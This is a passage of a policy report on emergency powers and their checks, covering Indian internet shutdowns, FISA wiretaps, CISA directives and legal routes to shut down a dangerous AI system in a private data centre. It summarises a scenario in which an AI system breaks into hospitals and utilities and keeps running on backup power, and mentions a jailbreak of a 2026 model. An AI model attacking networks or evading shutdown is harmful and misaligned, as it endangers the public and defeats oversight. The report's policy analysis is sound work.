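| Reports to the legislature | Expose a pattern of misuse | None |
| Court review | An outsider can cancel the order | None if it comes afterwards, hours or days if it comes first |
| Compensation | Makes careless or spiteful orders expensive | None, unless the official worries about the agency's budget |
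| Personal liability | Threatens the official directly | Possibly the whole emergency, if the official is afraid to act |

Most of these checks do little to slow the response because they apply after the order has gone out. Personal liability is the exception, since fear of a lawsuit can stop an official from giving the order. R Street Institute's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* imagines a fire that a city can stop only by tearing down houses at its edge, and asks who gets to decide. In a 1788 case, Pennsylvania's chief justice recalled that the lord mayor of London had refused to pull down forty wooden houses during the Great Fire of 1666. The mayor feared that the owners would sue him for trespass, and in the judge's telling half the city burned as a result.

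In 1853, California's supreme court held that John Geary, who had blown up a house in San Francisco to stop a fire, owed the owners nothing if the demolition had seemed necessary. The ruling removed officials' fear of personal liability but left the owners with the whole loss. It would be better if the government compensated owners and officials paid only if they acted in bad faith. Officials could then decide quickly, and their agency would still have a reason to be careful.

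### India's power to switch off the internet

India lets mid-level officials suspend telephone and internet services, and they have done so often enough to test several of these checks. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* gave the power to the home secretary of the central government or of a state, who is a senior civil servant, not a minister.

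The rules also pre-delegated the power to give the order. In "unavoidable circumstances", when getting the home secretary's direction first was not feasible, an officer whom the home secretary had authorised could give it. That officer had to be at least a joint secretary, two grades below a secretary. The order lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. A police officer of at least superintendent's rank delivered it to a contact whom each telecom company had named beforehand, so that the order arrived through a known channel.

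A review committee of three senior civil servants then had to decide whether the order complied with the Telegraph Act of 1885. A state's committee consisted of the chief secretary, the law secretary and a secretary from a department other than home affairs.

In November 2024 the government replaced these rules with the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*.

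| | 2017 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Normal authority | Home secretary | Same |
| Substitute | Authorised officer, at least a joint secretary | Same |
| Confirmation | Within 24 hours, or the order lapses | Same |
| Reasons | In the order, with no duty to publish | In the order, which the government must publish |
| Longest order | No limit until November 2020, then 15 days | 15 days |
| Milder measures | Not mentioned | The official must first consider whether other reasonable means would work |
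| Review committee | Meets within five working days and records its findings | Meets within five days and may set the order aside |

The new rules improve what happens after an order is given but hardly change who may give one or when. Both versions define the conditions for an order loosely. When members of parliament asked what "public emergency" meant, a home ministry representative referred them to the Telegraph Act, which did not define it.

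### What officials did with it

In August 2019 India's central government cut telephone and internet services in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, an editor at the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown. Five months later, on 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court held that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet, and that the 2017 telecom suspension rules did not permit indefinite suspensions. It required officials to publish every order, keep it proportionate and review it at least every seven working days.

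Bhasin's case settled the law for later shutdowns but did little for Kashmiris who were offline at the time. Instead of restoring internet access, the judges told officials to review their own orders, and in May 2020 they referred a further challenge to a committee led by the central home secretary. Global Voices' *India's internet shutdown crisis* (2025) notes that Kashmir went without 4G for 18 months.

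Jammu and Kashmir told Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it had issued 93 orders under this power since the judgment, and that 76 of them confirmed directions lower-ranking officers had already given (*Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact*, 2021). The exception for unavoidable circumstances had apparently become the usual procedure. The figures leave out any direction that lapsed unconfirmed, so they can't show whether a home secretary ever refused to confirm one.

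Neither the central government's telecoms department nor its home ministry kept records of how often states had suspended services or why. The telecoms department also did not know whether every state had a review committee, or whether any committee had ever overturned an order. Delhi still had no committee three years after the rules required one. ThePrint quoted the parliamentary committee's view that officials had "grossly misused" the rules.

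India's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked for a public database of every internet shutdown and for outsiders, such as retired judges, on the review committees. The government refused both requests, according to the Standing Committee's *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2023). It argued that a database was unnecessary because officials already had to publish their orders. But *India: Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) found that 11 of the 18 states that had shut down the internet were not publishing them. In February 2024, the Supreme Court of India clarified in *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* that the review committees' final decisions must also be public, though their deliberations need not be.

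Officials have clearly used the shutdown power for other purposes. Human Rights Watch counted 127 shutdowns from 2020 to 2022, and officials ordered 37 of them to stop cheating in school or recruitment exams, which is hard to call a public emergency. Because an exam ends within hours, the shutdown is over before the home secretary's 24-hour deadline and the review committee's five-day deadline. In March 2023, Punjab cut mobile internet across the state for three days while police looked for one separatist leader.

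Manipur shows how an emergency power can outlast its time limit. After ethnic violence broke out in May 2023, the state blocked the internet for the rest of the month. It then kept mobile services off for most of the time until December by issuing more than forty successive orders. These typically lasted about five days, and none came near the 15-day maximum. The limit did not restrain officials because the same officials could issue a new order whenever one expired.

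*One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026), by the digital rights group Access Now, recorded 65 internet shutdowns in India in 2025, down from 116 in 2023. Vision IAS's *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026) gives this as the lowest figure since 2017. Only Myanmar, where the army is fighting a civil war, had more. The 2024 rules may have contributed to the decline, but they took effect only in late November 2024, and the count for that year had already fallen to 84. The counts themselves are also disputed. SFLC.in, an Indian legal group, counted 96 shutdowns in 2023, 20 fewer than Access Now, and there is no official register to settle which figure is right.

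### The government's defence

Indian officials argue that rumours spread by phone can start a riot within hours, and that a short shutdown does less harm than the violence it prevents. A home ministry representative told the parliamentary committee that stopping inflammatory messages was "well worth the trouble" it caused, though he conceded that this estimate was slightly subjective. Officials added that calls and text messages still work during an internet shutdown, and that anyone affected can go to court.

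The argument about riots may be right in some cases, but neither ministry had studied whether shutdowns reduce violence. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, told the committee about research by Jan Rydzak, who found that shutdowns did not calm protests and could encourage violent forms of protest that need less coordination.

Some states were more careful. Bihar's representative described three shutdowns in two years, each confined to one district and none longer than five days. The state's own procedure kept government, banking and railway networks running. Kerala said it had not used the rules. This supports the government's claim that officials can use the power sparingly. But all these states worked under the same national rules, so the restraint came mainly from the officials.

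The government also defends the review committees as impartial because a state's law secretary is usually a judge on secondment. IFF's *A Draft to Disconnect* (2024) objects that the members are similar in rank to the official whose order they review, belong to the same branch of government, and hear only from the authority that issued the order. The objection concerned the draft of the 2024 rules, but the final rules keep the same membership and give telecom companies and customers no right to be heard. One judge on a panel of three, chaired by the state's most senior civil servant, is a weak safeguard when nobody argues against the order.

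The rules don't provide for compensation either. Mobile operators estimate that a shutdown costs them 24.5 million rupees an hour in each service area, most of which cover a state. At that rate, a five-day shutdown would cost them about 2.9 billion rupees, or roughly $40 million. The operators have a reason to estimate high, but a state that had to pay even a tenth of that amount would probably find a way to prevent exam cheating without shutdowns.

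### American wiretaps and the seven-day rule

Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a special court reviews surveillance, a job India gives to a committee of civil servants. The US government normally needs an order from the court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent inside the country. In an emergency the attorney general may start first, but must inform a judge at the time and apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses or the deadline passes, the surveillance must stop. The government then generally can't use what it learned as evidence unless someone's life is at risk.

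That last rule takes away much of what an abuser would gain. Network orders have no equivalent, because a judge can't undo the day a newspaper spent offline. Network orders therefore need faster review than wiretaps do.

Congress first set the deadline at 24 hours, then extended it to 72 hours after the attacks of September 2001 and to seven days in 2008. By early 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft had approved more than 170 emergency wiretaps and searches since the attacks, over three times as many as his predecessors had approved in the previous 23 years. A designer would hope to see the power used more after a real emergency, but the increase also shows how quickly an exceptional procedure can become familiar.

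The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rarely refuses an application. Justice Department reports show that it rejected 11 of about 33,900 from 1979 to 2012. The federal courts now publish a fuller count, which includes applications that the government withdrew after learning that they would fail. Of 1,318 applications in 2018, the judges refused 30 entirely and 42 in part, and changed 261 others, so about a quarter were not approved as proposed. These figures don't separate emergency cases, but the attorney general must tell congressional committees every six months how many emergency wiretaps began and how many the court then approved or refused. India's parliament could not get the equivalent figures for India.

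Critics object that the judge normally hears only the government. James Robertson, a former member of the court, said in 2013 that judges need to hear both sides. The court had no way to check what it was told about Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It approved all four applications to monitor him, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. Since 2015 the judges have had to consider appointing an independent lawyer when a case raises a new or significant legal issue, but there is still no one to argue against the government on an ordinary application.

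Requiring court review only after a wiretap begins still delays the start somewhat, because the attorney general must first be satisfied that the evidence would support a court order. Alberto Gonzales, then attorney general, told senators in 2006 that this required work by analysts and lawyers before anyone could start listening. He was defending a secret programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) had wiretapped Americans' international calls without going to the court at all.

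### Emergencies that outlast their occasion

Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites Brennan Center for Justice research that found more than 130 statutory powers that become available when an American president declares a national emergency. Most require little more than a signature on the declaration. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to keep declarations short. Under the act, each one expires after a year unless the president renews it, and both houses of Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it.

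President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents went on renewing the emergency for more than forty years, mostly to keep sanctions in place. Renewal takes only a notice from the president. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress ignored that duty for four decades.

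Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's consent. After the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Congress therefore needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency the president wants to continue.

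President Trump used this advantage in February 2019. Congress had refused him $5.6 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency to fund it. He came close to admitting that there was no emergency when he said "I didn't need to do this" but would "rather do it much faster". Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Courts let much of the construction continue during the lawsuits, and President Biden ended the emergency in 2021 before the Supreme Court ruled on whether it was lawful.

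Congress has ended a national emergency by resolution once, for COVID-19. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress passed the resolution despite President Biden's opposition. Biden signed it in April 2023, three years after the emergency began and a month before he had planned to end it himself.

The ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A president now needs the support of only 34 senators to keep an emergency going, but under the bill would need a majority in both houses. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* reports that the bill cleared committees in both houses in December 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress. In November 2026, the law professor Ilya Somin also argued for short expiry periods, congressional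 approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

### Whether to define emergency powers over AI

Two Cato Institute writers applied these worries to AI in October 2026. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could lead state and federal officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency happens. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected speech at risk.

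Frazier's warning fits the history of both countries. Braver and Somin write in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". A legislature can reduce the danger by granting a power early but letting officials use it only once an AI system is doing serious harm. That trigger would guard against exam-style misuse, but it could come too late against an attack that doubles every hour.

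The main reply to worries about abuse is that officials will act in an emergency with or without a written power, and that an undefined power is easier to abuse. Chachko and Linos's *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* defends emergency powers that have court review and expiry dates built in. Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022) opposes broad presidential powers, but notes that nine in ten national constitutions specify when the government may declare an emergency, who may do so and what powers follow. The American constitution mostly doesn't, and Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18* describes how presidents have instead claimed an inherent power to protect the nation that Congress can't limit, including for the NSA's wiretaps. Officials without a power designed for AI may likewise stretch one designed for something else, as critics could say happened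 with the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The NSA case also counts against this reply, because FISA already defined an emergency power and President Bush bypassed it. But the definition gave his critics a standard to judge him by. A federal judge ruled the programme unlawful in 2006, and the administration put it under the FISA court in January 2007, though an appeals court later threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had monitored them.

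India provides a more direct test. Before 2017, officials ordered shutdowns under a general public-order law. By Access Now's count, shutdowns roughly doubled between 2017 and 2018, the first full year under the new rules. Better counting and cheaper smartphones may explain some of the rise, but defining the power did not make officials use it less. The rules did give Bhasin's lawyers a text to argue from, and the judges relied on it when they banned indefinite shutdowns. Defining a power makes abuse easier to prove, but that helps only if someone independent can stop it.

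### Checks that work only on paper

India's review committees have the weakest record. They can now set orders aside, but the government could not say whether they had ever found one unlawful. The 24-hour confirmation looks much stronger and may stop some bad orders, but the only detailed figures show home secretaries confirming what their subordinates had done. Publication failed in most of the states that needed it because an order took effect even if nobody published it. Expiry failed in Manipur and in the Iran emergency because the person who wanted the power to continue could renew it alone. Congress's six-monthly review failed because skipping it had no consequence.

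FISA's deadline is better designed, since the surveillance has to end if the government does nothing. The court hears only the government's side, but its review still provides some check, and the reports to Congress at least let people outside the executive see how often the attorney general has used the power. Ordinary court challenges also work, but they are slow, so they are better at setting limits for the next emergency than at ending the current one.

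In the hospital case, the order already lapses at 7:25 unless the minister confirms it. The grant could also bar the agency from issuing a second order against the same server without approval from a judge, who must hear from the server's owner. It could also void any order that the agency does not post in a public register within an hour. The entry would leave out any detail that would help the attacker, and the hosting company would be free to reconnect the server if no entry appeared. Publishing the order afterwards would not delay the officer at 3:25 a.m., and a company losing £1 million an hour could be relied on to check the register.

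## Orders to isolate computer networks

American law has no close equivalent to the duty officer's written permission to disconnect a private company's server. The owner of a network can isolate it, and one federal agency can order other civilian agencies to isolate theirs. The other known powers belong to the president or to heads of departments, and the extent to which those powers cover private networks is unclear.

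### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 criminals encrypted its office computers and demanded a ransom. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators a month later (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021) that an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. and alerted the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began closing it at about 5:55, he said, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were shut.

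The supervisor did not need permission, because anyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to field operators, may stop work if they believe the company's systems are in danger. Blount's written testimony does not mention when he heard about the attack. Under questioning, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), he praised the supervisor's call but also spoke of "my decision and the employees' decision". He may therefore have had some part in it during the hour before the valves closed. The ransom was clearly his own decision. That evening he chose to negotiate, and the company paid $4.4 million the next day. This division makes sense because the shutdown was more urgent than the ransom, which could wait a few hours.

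The supervisor shut down the whole pipeline because nobody knew whether the malicious software had reached the computers that control it. A month later, investigators had found no evidence that it had. The shutdown may have been unnecessary, but it was reasonable given what the supervisor knew at 5 a.m.

Closing the pipeline took fifteen minutes, but Colonial did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, more than five days later. Engineers first had to check their systems for malicious software, and staff drove 29,000 miles inspecting the pipeline for signs of a physical attack. Colonial shortened the restart by keeping the pipeline under pressure and running some local lines by hand. Drivers fought in queues for petrol, and some filled rubbish bags with it. Blount's main worry on the first day was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services. A slow restart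 makes an isolation order harder to reverse, so whoever grants the authority should find out in advance how long a restart takes.

### Orders to federal agencies

In December 2015 Congress authorized the secretary of homeland security to issue emergency directives. The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* allows a directive when a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, flaw or incident seriously endangers an agency's information security. The directive can require the head of that agency to take any lawful action to protect its systems, including those a contractor runs for it. Another statute delegates the power to the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who doesn't have to try to reach the secretary first.

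Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold for issuing an order, but the law is stricter about what the order may contain. Each directive must state its reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means possible and last for the shortest practicable time. The department must tell the affected agencies and the White House budget director immediately, and report to Congress every year. Nobody has to confirm the order afterwards. That is less worrying than it would be in India, where officials suspend the public's internet access, because these orders go to the government's own agencies.

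The best-known directive concerned Orion, a SolarWinds program that many agencies used to manage their networks. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in its updates. On the night of Sunday 13 December, CISA (2020) announced *ED 21-01*, which told agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions immediately and to report by noon on Monday that they had done so. Disconnection was the only remedy CISA knew of at the time.

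President Trump had dismissed CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, less than four weeks earlier, so the acting director, Brandon Wales, issued the order. Wales could use the power because it belonged to the office.

The directive also needed corrections:

- Agencies were unsure what "disconnected" meant. CISA explained that they should take a machine off the network but leave it running if they could copy the evidence on it, and otherwise switch it off.
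- The order covered too many versions of Orion. Five days later CISA published a shorter list, having established that the others did not contain the malicious code.
- Reconnecting took much longer than disconnecting. On 6 January, 24 days after the order, agencies with signs of a deeper intrusion still had to keep their machines offline and consult CISA before rebuilding them.

CISA has used the power several times since. In September 2025, it ordered agencies to disconnect Cisco security devices that the company no longer supported, and to check and update the rest (CISA, *ED 25-03*). In February 2026, another directive gave agencies about a day to list certain Cisco networking systems and until 5 p.m. the following day to update them (MeriTalk, *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems*, 2026). That October, CISA gave agencies until a Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a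 programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026). These deadlines suit software updates but are too long for an attack that is wiping a hospital's disks, which does most of its damage much sooner.

A quick directive also depends on the director hearing about the threat in time. In November 2026, CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

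Emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies, not the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems. CISA can only advise everyone else. During the SolarWinds emergency, CISA (2021) encouraged state governments and private companies to read the directive. In 2025 it urged all organisations with the Cisco devices to act.

Private companies that work for the government are a partial exception. On the evening of 25 February 2026, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, emailed every provider in its marketplace. It told them that this was a real emergency, not a test, and that they had to act and report by CISA's deadline (FedRAMP, 2026). But such orders protect government information, so in an American version of the hospital case, CISA could make federal agencies stop using the update server but couldn't make the hosting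 company disconnect it from the hospitals.

If a directive would probably come too late, the same statute lets the secretary use the government's own intrusion-prevention systems on agency networks. The secretary must first notify the budget director and the head and chief information officer of each affected agency, and may not delegate the decision. Congress let the CISA director issue directives but reserved this faster power for a cabinet member, who is usually harder to reach. Congress may have worried more about one department operating inside another's network than about delay.

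### Cyber operations without the president's approval

President Obama came closer to Eisenhower's kind of pre-delegation in October 2012, when he signed *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, a secret directive on cyber operations. The Guardian published the text in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC.

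Under PPD-20, the president normally had to approve any operation meant or likely to disrupt computers inside the United States. The president also had to approve any operation that was likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths or serious economic harm. An exception covered "emergency cyber actions" against an imminent threat or a continuing attack. The defense secretary could order one if there was no opportunity to get the president's approval first. So could other department heads with suitable legal powers, under procedures approved by the president. The official had to determine that:

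- the action was necessary in national self-defence, to prevent imminent deaths or significant damage with lasting national effects on essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions;
- ordinary network defence or law enforcement would be inadequate or too slow, and no previously approved measure would be more appropriate;
- the action would probably not have significant consequences;
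- it would be non-lethal, and no larger or longer than the threat required;
- it was lawful, and coordinated with other departments where practicable.

If the action would affect computers inside the United States, the official also had to conclude that military support to civilian authorities could not prevent the harm. The president had to be told about the action as soon as feasible, but it could continue without the president's confirmation.

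The directive used "network defence" to mean work done by a network's owner or with the owner's consent. The emergency exception could therefore go further, in some circumstances letting officials disrupt a private computer without asking its owner. In the hospital case, it might have let them disrupt the update server.

The third condition is a problem because an attack that endangers the whole country may require a response that does serious economic harm. An official could not order such a response, such as disconnecting a large cloud company, without the president. Disconnecting one server would probably have met the condition.

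PPD-20 also set two standards that an official could easily confuse in an emergency. Responses to slower, persistent attacks had to be "not reasonably likely to" have significant consequences, while emergency actions had to be "reasonably likely not to" have them. An action with a 30 per cent chance of serious economic harm could pass the emergency test and fail the other one. The drafters may have wanted a looser standard for emergencies.

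Marc Ambinder reprinted most of the conditions in The Week's *What's an 'emergency cyber action'?* and thought they described something Americans would want their government to do. He objected to the government keeping them secret; even the phrase "emergency cyber action" was classified. Publishing the conditions would have let companies prepare for such an order.

President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. Critics of PPD-20 had complained that reviews by several departments delayed offensive operations, while supporters thought the reviews were needed to consider side effects. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* quotes a White House official who called the new framework much quicker. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech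 that it allows the president to delegate defined powers to the defense secretary for urgent military cyber operations.

Congress has also published some of the rules for operations abroad. A 2018 law allows the president and the defense secretary to have the military disrupt sustained cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, but only in foreign networks. If someone phoned an American hosting company claiming authority to disrupt its servers without the president's approval, the company would have no public text to check whether officials still have that authority.

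### The president's wartime power over communications

The broadest published power over private networks is in section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Congress extended it to wire communications in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Once the president has proclaimed a state or threat of war, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control. The power can last until six months after the war or threat ends. A separate provision on radio stations also applies in disasters and other national emergencies.

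Lawyers disagree about whether the president could use section 706 against the internet. The act defines wire communication broadly enough to include the equipment and services that carry a message, so it probably covers a company that carries internet traffic. A data centre that mainly does computing is less clearly a "facility for wire communication", a phrase Congress wrote in 1942 with telephones and telegraphs in mind.

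The trigger is another difficulty. A foreign government's attack on the power grid might well amount to a threat of war, but a criminal's attack on hospitals or an American company's accidental loss of control over an AI system probably would not. Closing a network would also silence everyone who used it, and the Supreme Court has held since 1997 that online speech has full constitutional protection.

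In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins argued that section 706 already gave the president sweeping authority over networks, and proposed a narrower power for cyber emergencies. Opponents called their bill an internet "kill switch", and Congress never passed it. In 2020 Senator Rand Paul and others proposed abolishing the existing emergency powers, also without success. No president has used section 706 to close part of the internet, so no court has decided whether the law allows it.

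Even the broadest reading would not help when the president is unreachable, because the power depends on a presidential proclamation. A president might be able to delegate the decision to close a particular network, but someone would still have to show that the proclamation was valid before a carrier obeyed.

### An AI system in a private data centre

In a Brown University paper of 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues describe six possible responses to danger from an AI system running in a private data centre, from the mildest to the most drastic. The table lists who would carry out each one and the main legal or institutional obstacles.

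| Step | Who acts | What may stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | The developer and the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer and the cloud provider | A company may refuse for commercial or legal reasons |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | The developer may not control the hardware |
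| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator may be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's operator | Many companies must comply, under laws that are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Officials have no quick lawful way to do it, and the site may have backup power or be abroad |

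Private companies carry out the first four steps, and they can act quickly if they have decided beforehand who may take them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Until such procedures work, an AI company could copy Colonial and let any employee stop a system that seems dangerous.

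The government's difficulties begin when the companies don't act. In one of the paper's scenarios, a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The developer's contract limits what the firm may sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted system or its hardware, so officials would have to deal with the firm, the data centre or the companies that connect it to the internet.

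The existing powers would be of little help to them. CISA could order civilian agencies to cut their own links to the system, but it could not order the hospitals to do the same. Using Section 706 would require a proclaimed threat of war, and the rules that replaced PPD-20 are secret. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

A judge can act fairly fast, because federal rules allow a temporary order of up to 14 days without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the FBI replace the servers behind Coreflood, a criminal network of hijacked computers, and tell the infected machines to stop running the Coreflood software. But Coreflood had operated for years, so government lawyers had time to prepare. In a new emergency they would have to find a law the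 firm was breaking, which could be hard if it had lost control by accident.

Cutting the electricity would be harder still. Grid operators may cut off customers to prevent a blackout, but a data centre drawing power normally would not cause one. A 2015 law lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders to protect the grid, but only after the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing, so nobody could use it while the president was unreachable. The law might apply if the AI system were attacking utilities, but probably not if it were attacking only hospitals.

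A utility might agree to cut a data centre's power without an order, though it would risk a lawsuit from the data centre. Even then, the servers might keep running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened after data centres lost their grid connection, and they therefore regard cutting the power as a weak last resort.

The paper deliberately examines a moderately dangerous system, because officials facing the end of civilisation might ignore the law. Even if they did, a utility's engineers would still have to decide whether to obey them. A new statute would not necessarily help, because it would need the clear trigger that AI emergencies lack.

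### Hospitals on the same network

An order to isolate one computer system can also cut off outsiders who rely on it. In February 2024 the American health company UnitedHealth found ransomware at Change Healthcare, a subsidiary that handled payments and prescription claims for much of the country. UnitedHealth immediately cut its connections to Change's data centres to stop the attack from spreading, and some services stayed down for weeks. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74 per cent reported effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The ransomware would have caused much of this disruption anyway, so the figure overstates the harm from isolation, but it does show how many hospitals can depend on one company's network.

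The size of the order matters a great deal. In an invented example, an AI system runs on 40 of the 2,000 machines in a data centre that also stores records for six hospitals. An official thinks that there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is attacking other networks. Stopping a real attack would prevent $40 million of damage. Disconnecting the 40 machines would stop it with a probability of 70 per cent, and disconnecting the whole building would raise that to 95 per cent. The larger order's extra benefit is

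0.50 × (0.95 − 0.70) × $40m = $5m.

If disconnecting the whole building costs the other customers $2 million an hour, it is worthwhile only when they are back online within two and a half hours, and Colonial Pipeline took more than five days to restart after its shutdown.

Suppose instead that the official disconnects the 40 machines first and the attack visibly continues, so the official knows it is real. If the larger order would stop every attack that the smaller one would, it has a 25-in-30 chance of stopping this one. If most of the damage is still to come, the larger order's expected benefit rises to about $33 million, enough to justify an outage of more than 16 hours. Starting with the smaller order therefore also gives the official better evidence for a larger one.

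These sums don't include harm to patients. A doctor who can't open a record may give a drug to someone who is allergic to it, and compensation would not undo the harm. The official should know before an emergency which customers provide urgent care. The data centre could list them, with telephone numbers that someone answers at night, and give them a separate connection that staff can leave on when disconnecting everyone else. The written grant could also require the agency head's approval before anyone cuts off a hospital. Hospitals would still need paper procedures and local copies of essential records, because the attack itself may disconnect them.

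## Orders to suspend an AI model

Suspending an AI model can affect users all over the world, whereas disconnecting a data centre affects the customers who share it. The US government first forced a company to withdraw a leading model in June 2026, using a law written to control exports.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that used it for defensive security work.

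Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on Thursday. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The following times for Friday come from press accounts and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

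| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Senior officials meet, with Bessent joining remotely on his way to Houston |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| About 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with officials |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
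| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. It was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, even inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

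Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover, although the letter did not require a shutdown. It did so because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, some of its own staff were foreign, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. The shutdown may have suited officials, who had spent the afternoon asking for one.

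Some reports say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. According to a source at the company, the 90 minutes began with the 1 p.m. call, so they ended almost three hours before the letter arrived. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". This is compatible with the source's account, because Amodei took part in three calls that afternoon. Another official's claim that the talks went on for hours early on Friday is harder to explain, unless officials were then speaking to someone else at Anthropic.

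Unreachable leaders played almost no part. Bessent was travelling but joined the morning meeting, and Lutnick was on some of the calls. Only Amodei was hard to reach. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports officials' claim that he was at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said that he came to the phone within 75 minutes and that the company had offered other executives in the meantime. Officials and Anthropic spent the rest of the afternoon arguing. Pre-delegation would have saved only the time officials spent trying to persuade the company, and if they had succeeded, they would not have needed an order.

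### Whether using a model counts as an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in specified countries, including Russia and China. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits badly because Lutnick restricted every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, and did not specify a military intelligence use.

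American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released." Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. The department could still argue that a foreign company can extract some of the technology by training its own model on thousands of Fable's answers.

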